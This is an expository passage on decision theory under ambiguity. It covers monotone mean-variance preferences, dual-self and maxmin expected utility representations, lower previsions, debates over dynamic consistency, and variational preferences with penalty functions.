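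Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004) repair the rule in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* by keeping the penalty but taking the minimum only over valid probabilities, so w must lie between 0 and 1. For (0, 10), the minimum is at w = 1, where the expectation is 0 and the penalty is 0.5, so the profile is worth 0.5. Profiles whose slopes were already non-negative keep their old values.

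Maccheroni and colleagues show that the repaired value equals the mean-variance value of a truncated profile, in which the high entries are cut off at the largest level that leaves none of them more than 1 above the new average. For (0, 10) the cut is at 2, and the mean-variance rule values (0, 2) at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Any monotone aggregator that agrees with the mean-variance rule at (0, 2) must value (0, 10) at 0.5 or more. The repair is the lowest monotone aggregator that agrees with the original wherever the original is monotone, and therefore the closest to it.

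The consequences are larger in their portfolio example. An investor divides her wealth between a safe asset that returns 1 and a risky one that returns between 0.97 and 1.03 in four states and more than 1.03 in a fifth state, which has probability 0.1. The multiple of the variance is now 5, and the entries are payoffs in states instead of expectations under priors.

| Return in the fifth state | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 3 |
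|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the risky asset, mean-variance | 2.08 | 1.36 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Share in the risky asset, monotone version | 2.08 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

A share above 1 means that the investor borrows to buy. As the asset improves, the mean-variance investor sells almost all of it. The monotone investor also sells a little at first. This is reasonable because a smaller holding protects her in the bad states and the fifth state still pays well. Once the minimising probabilities give the fifth state no weight, further increases in its return have no effect.

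The repaired aggregator values (0, 2), (0, 10) and (0, 1000) all at 0.5. This insensitivity has drawn criticism, and *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) proposes a broader class of preferences that distinguishes such cases. The plain minimum has the same defect, since it values all three at 0, and monotonicity allows this. For every increase to raise the value, the minimising weights must all be positive, as they are in Ellsberg's blend of an average and a minimum when the best estimate gives weight to every prior.

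Monotonicity in profiles is a stronger demand than monotonicity in states. In the urn, an act with utility 22.5 on black, −7.5 on yellow and 0 on red has the profile (0, 10), which is at least as good as nothing under both scenarios. Rejecting it in favour of nothing violates monotonicity in profiles but not monotonicity in states, because the act loses if the ball is yellow. If w can range from −1/2 to 3/2, every P_μ is a probability distribution, and an act that is better in every state never has a lower value. But the act above is worth −3, because the minimum falls on a prior with no black balls, which is outside the convex hull of the scenario set. Monotonicity in profiles prevents the chooser from relying on priors that are not mixtures of the scenarios.

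### Concavity

The Hurwicz rule, which Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, gives a fixed weight to the lowest entry of a profile and the remaining weight to the highest. It is monotone and translation-invariant. With equal weights, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) each have value 0.5, but their even mixture, (0, 0.5, 0.5), has value 0.25, so the rule is not concave.

Conjugation fails for this aggregator because every weight vector μ has an infinite penalty, so the formula gives every profile an infinite value. The aggregator assigns t/2 to the profile (t, 0, 0), whose average under μ is tμ₁. If μ₁ is below 1/2, the difference grows without limit as t increases, and the penalty on μ is infinite. The same holds for the second and third entries, and at least one of three weights that sum to 1 must be below 1/2.

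A maximum over several penalty functions can replace the single penalty. For any fixed profile h, define

Φ_h(g) = Φ(h) + min_θ (g(θ) − h(θ)).

Every entry of g is at least the corresponding entry of h plus this minimum, so monotonicity and translation invariance give Φ(g) ≥ Φ_h(g), with equality at g = h. Hence Φ(g) is the maximum of Φ_h(g) over h. The lowest entry of g − h is also its lowest average under any weights, so

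Φ(g) = max_h min_μ { ∫g dμ + α_h(μ) }, with α_h(μ) = Φ(h) − ∫h dμ.

In *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem of this form for preferences over acts with finitely many states, and in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Xia (2020) extends it to infinitely many. They interpret it as a game in which an optimistic self picks a penalty function to make the value high, and a pessimistic self then picks a probability to make it low. Xia also shows that the game is unnecessary if the maximum and the minimum can be swapped for every act without changing the value, because the supremum of the penalties then serves as a single penalty.

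The formula alone has limited content, because any monotone, translation-invariant aggregator satisfies it, but it is more informative when the collection of penalties is small. If the aggregator is also positively homogeneous, as the Hurwicz rule is, the optimistic self chooses among sets of probabilities, and the value is the highest of the minima over those sets. With three entries and equal Hurwicz weights on the highest and lowest, three sets suffice. The i-th set contains all probabilities that put at least 1/2 on entry i. For (0, 0, 1), the optimistic self chooses the third set, and the pessimistic self puts the remaining half on a zero.

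Chandrasekher and colleagues connect the overlap among such sets to the chooser's preference for hedging. A chooser values every hedge, as concavity requires, only if all the probabilities that matter belong to every set. If all the sets share at least one probability, the chooser still welcomes a mixture of equally good acts when it removes all uncertainty about the priors. If the sets share a probability only when taken k at a time, this holds for mixtures of at most k acts. In the example, any two sets share a point, such as (1/2, 1/2, 0), but all three share none. Under the Hurwicz rule, mixing (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore does not lower the value, but an equal mixture of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each valued at 1/2, is valued at 1/3.

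This flexibility is useful for the urn with ten colours. Many subjects prefer a bet on one colour to a known chance of 1/10, which concavity rules out, yet most prefer a known chance of 1/2 to a bet on five of the ten colours. If the scenario set contains every composition and the Hurwicz rule puts weight 0.7 on the minimum, a bet on one colour and a bet on five colours are both worth 0.3. This is between 1/10 and 1/2, so the rule reproduces both choices, but it implausibly values the two bets equally. A smaller scenario set would give them different values.

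The Hurwicz rule cannot describe someone who seeks ambiguity in familiar matters and avoids it elsewhere, because under that rule a person's attitude to ambiguity has the same sign for every event. Chandrasekher and colleagues allow for both attitudes by giving the pessimistic and optimistic selves different sets of priors. Suppose the pessimistic self must keep the chance that the domestic stock market rises at 1/2 but may vary everything else, and the optimistic self must do the same for the foreign market. With equal weight on each self, a bet on the domestic market is worth 0.75 whether it is on a rise or a fall, and a bet on the foreign market is worth 0.25 either way. A field survey of investors found such reversals, but the average difference between domestic and foreign markets was small because some investors had the opposite pattern.

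Mark Machina's 2009 example challenges concavity more directly. Half the balls in an urn are red or blue and half are green or purple, but the proportions within each half are unknown. Let b be the chance of blue and g the chance of green, each between 0 and 1/2.

| Act | Red | Blue | Green | Purple | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 50 + 100b + 100g |
| B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 50 + 200g |
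| C | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 + 200b |
| D | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 + 100b + 100g |

The preferences are B over A and C over D. A and D have the same profile, halfway between those of B and C, so a concave aggregator must value it at least as highly as the worse of B and C and cannot produce both preferences. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) explains the pattern with two sets of priors. One fixes b at 1/4 and lets g vary, and the other fixes g at 1/4 and lets b vary. By choosing between these sets, the optimistic self can remove one unknown but not both. B and C each depend on one unknown and are worth 100, while A and D depend on both and are worth 75. The two sets share the prior with b = g = 1/4, so this chooser still shows Ellsberg's aversion to unknown odds.

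### Weaker forms of uncertainty aversion

A condition weaker than concavity allows for a chooser who values only perfect hedges. Concavity requires a preference for mixing even when the mixture removes little uncertainty. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility and Weak Uncertainty Aversion*, give an example with two bets. One pays $105 on red and $95 on green, the other pays $95 on red and $105 on green, and both pay nothing on blue or black. A coin toss between the bets evens out the $10 difference but leaves the uncertainty about whether they pay at all. Their weaker axiom requires only that, if two acts are equally good and some mixture of them yields the same utility in every state, the mixture is at least as good as either act.

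If Gilboa and Schmeidler's other axioms are kept, the value of an act can be proved to be the lower of two numbers. The first is the maximum, over sets of priors, of the minimum expected utility within each set. The second is the minimum, over the same sets, of the maximum expected utility within each set.

The reason is a symmetry that holds for any monotone, translation-invariant Φ with Φ(0) = 0. Let Φ*(g) = −Φ(−g), which exchanges maxima and minima, and let Ψ(g) be the smaller of Φ(g) and Φ*(g). Suppose g and h average to a constant k, so that h = 2k − g. Translation invariance gives

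Ψ(h) = min { 2k − Φ*(g), 2k − Φ(g) } = 2k − max { Φ(g), Φ*(g) }.

Adding Ψ(g) to both sides gives Ψ(g) + Ψ(h) ≤ 2k. If g and h are equally good, each is therefore worth at most k, the value of the perfect hedge. Conversely, suppose Φ values equal-weight hedges in this way. The profile −g + Φ(g) − Φ(−g) is worth Φ(g), and its even mixture with g is the constant (Φ(g) − Φ(−g))/2. This constant must be at least Φ(g), so Φ*(g) ≥ Φ(g), and the smaller of the two is Φ(g).

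For the Hurwicz rule, Φ* swaps the weights on the lowest and highest entries, so the rule satisfies the weaker axiom exactly when the weight on the lowest entry is at least 1/2.

The same calculation covers unequal mixtures under positive homogeneity, but not with general penalties, for which Nakamura and Yanagita give a counterexample. If utilities are unbounded, their formula with penalties describes exactly the monotone, translation-invariant preferences that value perfect hedges made from equal parts of two equally good acts.

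### Translation invariance

The geometric mean of two positive entries, Φ(g) = √(g₁g₂), is monotone and concave, and it values a constant profile k at k. At (1, 4) it equals 2, and its slopes are 1 and 1/4. They sum to 5/4, so they are not probabilities. A dual formula still exists:

√(g₁g₂) = min { p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ : p₁, p₂ > 0 and p₁p₂ = 1/4 }.

p₁ and p₂ reflect both how likely each prior is judged to be and a change of scale. Only pairs that sum to 1 give an expected utility.

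Translation invariance means that a sure gain leaves caution unchanged. The geometric mean violates this condition. It is 0.5 below the average for the profile (1, 4), but only about 0.15 below it for (6, 9), which adds 5 to each entry and so has the same disagreement. Translation invariance also rules out avoiding unknown odds for gains while seeking them for losses, as subjects in some experiments do, because a bet that loses 1 on black is worth −1 plus the value of a bet that wins 1 on any other colour.

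Translation invariance also strengthens a weaker condition on mixtures. An aggregator is quasi-concave if a mixture of two profiles is never worth less than the worse of the two:

Φ(λg + (1−λ)h) ≥ min { Φ(g), Φ(h) }.

Quasi-concavity depends only on how the aggregator ranks profiles, whereas concavity also depends on the values it assigns them. The product g₁g₂ ranks positive profiles as the geometric mean does, so it is also quasi-concave. But it is not concave, because its value at (2, 2), the midpoint of (1, 1) and (3, 3), is 4, which is less than the average of its values at those two points, (1 + 9)/2 = 5.

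For a translation-invariant aggregator the two conditions are equivalent. Concavity always implies quasi-concavity. For the converse, *Intrinsic risk measures* (2016) shifts one financial position by a constant until both are equally risky, and the same step works here. Let d = Φ(g) − Φ(h), so that h + d is worth Φ(g). Quasi-concavity gives

Φ(λg + (1−λ)(h + d)) ≥ Φ(g).

By translation invariance, the left side equals Φ(λg + (1−λ)h) + (1−λ)d. Subtracting (1−λ)d from both sides gives

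Φ(λg + (1−λ)h) ≥ Φ(g) − (1−λ)(Φ(g) − Φ(h)) = λΦ(g) + (1−λ)Φ(h),

which is concavity.

The proof applies quasi-concavity only to two profiles of equal value. The aggregator is therefore concave if a mixture of two equally good acts is always at least as good as either, an axiom about choice that can be stated without numbers. In finance, if a regulator wants diversification never to raise the required capital above that of the riskier position, the capital requirement must be convex. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) points out that this step to convexity relies on a liquid riskless asset, which translation invariance assumes.

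### Positive homogeneity

The theorem holds without positive homogeneity, the condition that Φ(tg) = tΦ(g) for every t > 0. If this condition is added, the minimal penalty can take only two values.

Replacing g by tg multiplies Φ(g) − ∫g dμ by t and leaves the set of bounded profiles unchanged, so α(μ) = tα(μ) for every t > 0. The expression is 0 at g = 0, so α(μ) cannot be negative and must be either 0 or infinity.

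Adding positive homogeneity makes the aggregator a plain minimum over the weights with zero penalty. Conversely, any such minimum is positively homogeneous, so no maxmin rule could match the urn chooser with the tolerance of 0.1 at both levels of stakes. The monotone mean-variance rule also violates positive homogeneity, because it values (0, 1) at 0.375 and (0, 2) at 0.5, which is less than twice as much.

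Together with concavity, positive homogeneity also governs sums:

Φ(g + h) = 2Φ(½g + ½h) ≥ Φ(g) + Φ(h).

Two profiles, even identical ones, are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. Without homogeneity, a second copy of the same risk can be worth less than the first, as with the two copies of (0, 1) that make up (0, 2).

| Property | Effect on the dual formula | Example |
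|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Weights are non-negative | Mean minus half the variance lacks it: at (0, 10) the weights are 3 and −2 |
| Concavity | One penalty function recovers the aggregator | The Hurwicz rule lacks it and needs a maximum over several |
| Translation invariance | Weights sum to 1, and quasi-concavity implies concavity | The geometric mean lacks it: at (1, 4) the slopes sum to 5/4 |
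| Positive homogeneity | The minimal penalty is 0 or infinite | The minimum has it; the monotone mean-variance rule, with its chi-square penalty, does not |

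## Gilboa and Schmeidler: the lowest expectation over a set of priors

A positively homogeneous aggregator with the other three properties is a worst case with no penalty. An economist can observe only a person's preferences between acts, not the aggregator itself. In *Maxmin expected utility*, the 1989 version of their paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave conditions on preferences alone that hold exactly when the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors.

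### The axioms and the theorem

Acts, as in Anscombe and Aumann, assign a lottery to each state. X ≽ Y means that X is at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y means that X is better than Y, and X ∼ Y means that the two are equally good. The numbers λ and κ lie strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | The chooser can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X; if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
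| Certainty independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant act preserves their order | For constant Z: X ≻ Y if and only if λX + (1−λ)Z ≻ λY + (1−λ)Z |
| Continuity | No act is infinitely better or worse than another | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then λX + (1−λ)Z ≻ Y ≻ κX + (1−κ)Z for some λ and κ |
| Monotonicity | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall | If X(s) ≽ Y(s) for every s, then X ≽ Y |
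| Uncertainty aversion | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either | If X ∼ Y, then λX + (1−λ)Y ≽ X |
| Non-degeneracy | The chooser is not indifferent among all acts | X ≻ Y for some X and Y |

The first five axioms hold if and only if there are a utility function u, linear in the probabilities of a lottery, and a non-empty, closed, convex set C of probabilities on states such that

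X ≽ Y if and only if min_{Q∈C} E_Q[u(X)] ≥ min_{Q∈C} E_Q[u(Y)].

The function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. C is unique exactly when the sixth axiom also holds, since a chooser who is indifferent among all acts fits any C. The probabilities in C may be only finitely additive. Lotteries make the proof easier, but the rule does not require them. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) characterised it for Savage's acts, whose outcomes need not be lotteries.

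Certainty independence was the new axiom. Gilboa and Schmeidler defend it partly by arguing that a person can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one, and so is less likely to reverse a preference after mixing. The urn with two compositions shows why they could not require independence for mixtures with arbitrary acts. If the chooser values each act at half its average plus half its minimum, red is worth 1/3 and black 1/4. An equal mixture of black and yellow has the flat profile (1/3, 1/3) and is worth 1/3. An equal mixture of red and yellow has the profile (5/12, 1/4), with an average of 1/3 and a minimum of 1/4, and is worth 7/24. The order reverses because yellow hedges black but not red. Mixing both bets equally with a sure utility of k instead gives 1/6 + k/2 for red and 1/8 + k/2 for black, so the chooser still prefers red.

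### From preferences to an aggregator

For constant acts, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then gives u, which we can scale so that its range includes every number from −1 to 1.

Each act X is at least as good as the worst lottery it yields in any state and no better than the best one. By continuity, some mixture of those two lotteries is exactly as good as X. We call this mixture, a constant act, W and set V(X) = u(W). By monotonicity, two acts with the same utility in every state are equally good, so V(X) depends only on the list of utilities g = u(X), and we can write V(X) = I(g). Monotonicity of the preference also makes I monotone.

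Certainty independence delivers two properties at once. Let Z be a constant act with utility k. Since X ∼ W, mixing both with Z keeps them equally good, and therefore

I(λg + (1−λ)k) = λI(g) + (1−λ)k.

Setting k = 0 gives I(λg) = λI(g), which is positive homogeneity. It also lets us extend I from lists within the range of u to all bounded lists, by shrinking a list until it fits and then scaling its value back up. Setting λ = 1/2 and doubling both sides gives I(g + k) = I(g) + k, which is translation invariance. (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini's weaker version of the axiom preserves only this second property.)

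We still need to prove concavity. Uncertainty aversion gives the concavity inequality for two lists of equal value, and translation invariance extends it to any two lists, as in the argument from quasi-concavity.

The general theorem now applies to I, with states in place of priors. It gives

I(g) = min_Q { E_Q[g] + c(Q) },

and homogeneity forces c(Q) to be 0 or infinite. The set C consists of the probabilities with zero penalty:

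C = { Q : E_Q[g] ≥ I(g) for every g }.

Each inequality in this definition cuts out a closed half-space, so C is closed and convex. It is not empty, because I takes finite values. Ball defines C in the same way and uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to find the minimising probability for each list. In their own proof, Gilboa and Schmeidler instead build C from individual probabilities. For each list g with a positive value, they separate two convex sets of lists by a hyperplane. From the hyperplane they obtain a probability under which g has expectation I(g) and no list has an expectation below its value. They then take C to be the closed convex hull of all these probabilities.

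To see that C is unique, suppose that C₁ and C₂ both represent the preferences and that C₁ contains some Q outside C₂. A separating hyperplane gives a list f with E_Q[f] below the minimum of E[f] over C₂, so the value of f is lower under C₁ than under C₂. After rescaling f to fit the range of u, we can find a constant act whose utility lies between the two values. This act ranks above f under C₁ and below f under C₂, so the two sets cannot represent the same preferences. The argument works even when utilities are bounded, but it shows uniqueness only among plain minima. A general penalty is not unique in the bounded case, and some penalties with finite positive values can represent the same choices as C.

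### States as priors, and a given scenario set

The theorem fits the two-step model of scenario sets and aggregators in two ways. One is to treat each state s as the prior that gives s probability 1. The expected utility of X under that prior is u(X(s)), so the profile of X is u(X). Weights over the scenario set are then probabilities of states, and the aggregator Φ is the functional I from the proof. On this reading, the chooser starts with no probabilities, and C comes entirely from preferences.

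The other way starts from a given scenario set and takes Φ to be the minimum over it. Every mixture of the priors has an expected utility at least as high as the lowest one in the set, so adding all the mixtures and their limits does not change the minimum. The enlarged set is the closed convex hull of the scenario set, and by uniqueness it is C. An observer of choices can therefore recover the hull but not the original scenario set. For example, someone who considers only 15 or 45 black balls makes the same choices as someone who considers every number from 15 to 45.

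With half the average plus half the minimum, C is smaller than the hull. Let P* be the equal mixture of the two compositions and H their hull. For any list f of utilities,

½E_{P*}[f] + ½ min_{Q∈H} E_Q[f] = min_{Q∈H} E_{½P*+½Q}[f].

Each member of C lies halfway between P* and some prior in H, so the weight on the composition with few black balls ranges only from 1/4 to 3/4. The chance of black then ranges from 1/4 to 5/12 instead of from 1/6 to 1/2.

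### Lower envelopes in statistics

Statisticians had reached the same mathematical object by other routes. The lowest expectation over a set of probabilities, seen as a function of the gamble, is called the lower envelope of the set. Peter Huber's *Robust Statistics* (1981), a book on procedures that still work when the data depart somewhat from the assumed distribution, characterises such envelopes for finitely many states. Peter Walley developed the idea into a general theory, set out in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). His basic quantity is the lower prevision L(f), the highest price a person is willing to pay for a gamble f. Lower previsions on all bounded gambles are coherent if they satisfy

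L(f) ≥ inf f, L(tf) = tL(f) for t > 0, and L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

Coherent lower previsions are exactly the lower envelopes of sets of probabilities. This follows from the general theorem. The third condition gives L(f + k) ≥ L(f) + k, and applying it again with −k gives the reverse inequality, so L is translation-invariant. If f ≥ g in every state, then L(f) ≥ L(g) + L(f − g) ≥ L(g), so L is monotone. The last two conditions make L concave. Researchers in Föllmer and Schied's field call the same functionals, with the sign reversed, coherent risk measures.

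Gilboa and Schmeidler name several forerunners. Cedric Smith proposed intervals of priors in 1961 and tried to derive them from the odds a person would offer. Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 that a statistician with no prior over the possible distributions minimise the largest expected loss. If C is the set of distributions a statistician considers possible, the axioms imply Wald's rule but not Savage's variant, which minimises the largest regret.

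The difference between an envelope of expectations and one of probabilities matters because the lowest probability of each event does not determine C. Take three states and let C be the line segment between the priors (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The prior (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) gives every event at least its lowest probability in C, but it is not in C. An act with utilities −1, 2 and 0 is worth 0.4 under C, but only 0.2 if we add every prior that meets these bounds. Schmeidler's earlier model, which uses a single non-additive probability v, therefore differs from the maxmin rule in general. The two agree when v is convex, meaning that v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B, and C is the set of all priors that give each event A a probability of at least v(A). If v is not convex, a chooser in Schmeidler's model can violate uncertainty aversion, which no maxmin chooser does,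 so neither model includes the other.

### The charge of paranoia

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that the minimising prior is not a belief. The argument is a reply to the common criticism that the maxmin rule is paranoid because the chooser seems to expect the worst. In the example, the minimising prior changes with the bet. The chance of black is 1/4 in the prior used to value a bet on black and 5/12 in the prior used to value a bet on yellow, so a chooser who considers both bets believes neither number.

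The complaint also depends on C containing everything the chooser thinks possible, which the axioms don't require. The chooser above considers a composition with a 1/6 chance of black, but that prior is not in C. Preferences determine C, and preferences reflect attitude as well as information. With two compositions, the average is half the minimum plus half the maximum, so the chooser's rule of half the average plus half the minimum equals 3/4 of the minimum plus 1/4 of the maximum, which is a Hurwicz rule. The same choices could therefore come from someone who thinks both compositions are possible and follows that rule, or from someone who is sure that the chance of black is between 1/4 and 5/12 and values each bet at its lowest expectation. Nehring cites Siniscalchi's result that such replications are available in many cases, so C can understate how much a person is unsure of.

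C can also overstate it. Suppose there are four states and a person values each act at the average of its two lowest utilities. Then C contains every prior that gives no state a probability above 1/2. But the person's ranking of acts depends only on how many states yield each utility, just as it would if the person were certain that the four states were equally likely and gave bad outcomes extra weight. Nehring, following Massimo Marinacci, thinks there is a strong argument for attributing to this person the belief that the states are equally likely.

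The charge is stronger when further axioms tie C to information. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues do this in *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2008) with two preference relations and one set of priors. An act is objectively better if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior, and subjectively better if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. An axiom of caution links the two relations by requiring the chooser to take a sure outcome unless the act is objectively at least as good. If the priors give black a chance from 1/6 to 1/2, a cautious chooser must prefer a sure utility of 0.2 to the bet on black. The chooser who uses half the average would take the bet. Nehring concedes that basing the whole decision on one extreme prior is a real defect of the rule in this form.

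Nehring also objects to the obvious remedy of shrinking the set towards a central prior, because no prior is neutral. Someone who knows nothing about a ball's colour might centre the set on a 1/2 chance of black if the states are black and not black, but on 1/3 if the states are black, yellow and green. This objection is serious for a theory that derives the centre from ignorance, but weaker for Ellsberg's rule, where the centre is the chooser's own best estimate.

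### Choices over time

A special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* in November 2009 debated a deeper objection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because the chooser acts once. They adopt a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler's later work, which counts a choice as rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analyzed. They then consider someone who chooses as Ellsberg described but has to make decisions in stages.

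*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a 2008 draft, gives examples that can be restated for the urn in which red is the known colour. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the chooser wins; if not, the chooser bets on red or on black. Before the announcement, planning to bet on red is equivalent to a bet on red-or-yellow, and planning to bet on black is equivalent to a bet on black-or-yellow. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the chooser updates every prior in C by Bayes' rule, which turns a chance q of black into q/(1/3 + q).

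| Option | Value if C contains every composition | Value if black is between 1/4 and 5/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Before: plan to bet on red | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Before: plan to bet on black | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| After "not yellow": bet on red | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| After "not yellow": bet on black | 0 | 3/7 |

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the first set of priors. The second set, which comes from the milder rule, produces the same reversal, in which the chooser plans to bet on black and then prefers red.

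A naive chooser, who does not foresee the change, may pay a small fee for this sequence instead of taking red-or-yellow outright. She ends up with red-or-yellow minus the fee, which is worse in every state. A chooser who foresees the change would give up almost 1/3 in utility under the first set, or almost 1/12 under the second, to bet without hearing the announcement.

She could also bind herself to the original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that she must then respond to sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless she gives up a utility of s before the draw. At s = 0.3 she gives it up, since black-or-yellow is worth 2/3 − 0.3 ≈ 0.37 and the bet on red alone only 1/3. At s = 0.4 she doesn't. On hearing "not yellow", she bets on black in the first case and on red in the second, although the two cases now differ only by the 0.3 she can no longer recover.

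Among defenders of ambiguity aversion, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff change the updating rule so that the chooser can discard priors that would upset her plan. If C contains every possible composition of the urn, dropping the priors that give black less than 1/6 makes the two bets equally good after "not yellow". Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs then depend on what a yellow ball would have paid, even though she knows the ball is not yellow. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead consider only cases where no reversal can occur. Their condition, rectangularity, requires C to contain every prior that combines one member's probabilities for the possible announcements with another member's conditional probabilities. The condition holds in the urn if the announcement is whether the ball is red, but fails if it is whether the ball is yellow. A prior with no black balls gives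 "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, and a prior with no yellow balls gives red a conditional probability of 1/3 after that announcement. The combined prior gives red a probability of 1/9, which no member of C does.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts the examples and agrees that naive choice is irrational, but denies that the other behavior in them is embarrassing. Expected utility has two attractive properties in staged decisions. Consequentialism means a choice depends only on what can still happen. Dynamic consistency means the chooser carries out the plan that was best at the start. Together they are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, so anyone with Ellsberg's preferences must give up part of at least one. Siniscalchi keeps consequentialism and lets the chooser pick the best plan she will follow.

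On this view, she refuses the announcement because the option without it lets her commit to black, not because she dislikes information. If she could commit in both cases, information could never hurt, because she could commit to ignoring it. Siniscalchi gives a variant in which it would help. She can bet on "red or yellow" or on black alone, and the announcement adds a strategy of betting on yellow when the ball is yellow and on black when it is not. Under the first set of priors, the announcement raises her best value from 1/3 to 2/3 if she can commit. If she cannot, she foresees that she will bet on red after "not yellow", and the gain disappears.

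Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is fighting a craving, whereas a model of uncertainty is something the chooser made and can revise. Siniscalchi answers that we should study preferences a person keeps after reflection, and that someone who keeps these preferences has already declined to revise them. This answer clears such a person of incoherence, but she still pays to avoid free information, and someone deciding whether to adopt the rule can reasonably count that against it.

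Al-Najjar and Weinstein prefer to explain Ellsberg's choices as a mistake. Outside the laboratory, people who offer bets often know more than we do or can influence the odds, so it is sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds. Subjects carry this habit over to an urn that nobody can manipulate. In their *Rejoinder*, they still grant that the Bayesian approach does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

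Nehring agrees that the usual models have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be a rational response to ambiguity, but he doubts that the dynamic examples are decisive. If ambiguity aversion is rational, the difficulties they show may be real. He proposes giving up completeness instead of independence. A person then prefers one act to another only when it is better under every reasonable prior, and updating each prior does not reverse her preferences. When the ranking depends on the prior, she looks for the available option with the most even support.

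Nehring illustrates this with Pascal's wager and many rival gods. A secular life is worth −10 if a god exists and 0 if none does. A religious life is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does. Picking one of m faiths at random yields −11 + 20/m if one of the gods exists, which is below −10 when there are more than 20 faiths. Random choice is then worse than a secular life in every case, and since nothing favours one faith over another, Nehring concludes that the secular life is the better-supported choice. If only one faith were available, this argument would not apply and the choice between that faith and a secular life could go the other way, so no function V(X) of the act alone can represent such choices. Nehring shows that if the person must also rank acts consistently across all sets of options, their choices again follow the maxmin rule, with C equal to the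 set of reasonable priors. He calls the result semi-rational.

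## Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini: adding a penalty

Certainty independence forces the penalty in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem to be 0 or infinite, because it makes the value of an act scale with its utilities. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replaced certainty independence with a weaker axiom and obtained a minimum over priors of expected utility plus a penalty that can take other values. Economists call preferences of this form variational.

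### A weaker form of independence

Both axioms concern mixtures with constant acts, denoted here by Z and W. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues state certainty independence in a form that makes the difference between the two axioms easy to see. The numbers λ and κ lie strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty independence | λX + (1−λ)Z ≽ λY + (1−λ)Z | κX + (1−κ)W ≽ κY + (1−κ)W |
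| Weak certainty independence | λX + (1−λ)Z ≽ λY + (1−λ)Z | λX + (1−λ)W ≽ λY + (1−λ)W |

Certainty independence lets us change both the constant act and the weight on it. The weak version lets us change only the constant act.

The urn chooser with a tolerance of 0.1 satisfies the weak axiom and violates the strong one. She values a profile at its average or at its lowest entry plus 0.1, whichever is smaller. The bet on black, with profile (1/6, 1/2), is worth 0.267 to her, so she prefers a sure utility of 0.3. Now suppose her choice takes effect only with probability 0.3, and otherwise she gets a consolation prize with utility 0. The bet is then worth 0.10 and the sure outcome 0.09, so she prefers the bet. Certainty independence forbids this reversal. If the consolation prize has utility 1 instead, both values rise by 0.7, to 0.80 and 0.79, and she still prefers the bet, as the weak axiom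 requires.

The case for the weak axiom is that the consolation prize is the same whichever option she picks, and she receives it only when her choice has no effect. Changing the weight, however, changes how much the unknown composition of the urn matters to her.

### The theorem and the penalty

Gilboa and Schmeidler's other axioms stay in place, including non-degeneracy, though continuity takes a slightly stronger form: the weights λ for which λX + (1−λ)Y is at least as good as Z must form a closed set, and so must the weights for which it is at most as good. Preferences satisfy these axioms and weak certainty independence if and only if there are a non-constant utility function u, linear in the probabilities of a lottery, and a penalty c such that

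X ≽ Y if and only if min_Q { E_Q[u(X)] + c(Q) } ≥ min_Q { E_Q[u(Y)] + c(Q) }.

Q ranges over all probabilities on states, including those that are only finitely additive, and c is convex and lower semicontinuous, with a minimum of 0. Maccheroni and colleagues interpret u as the chooser's attitude to risk and c as her attitude to ambiguity.

Preferences also determine the smallest such penalty. Let x_X be a constant act exactly as good as X, which economists call a certainty equivalent of X. Then

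c*(Q) = sup_X { u(x_X) − E_Q[u(X)] }.

This is the conjugation formula written in observable quantities. An experimenter who knows u can find the certainty equivalent of an act and subtract the act's expected utility under Q from the utility of that certainty equivalent. This difference is a lower bound on the penalty at Q, and the smallest penalty is the least number that satisfies the bounds from all acts.

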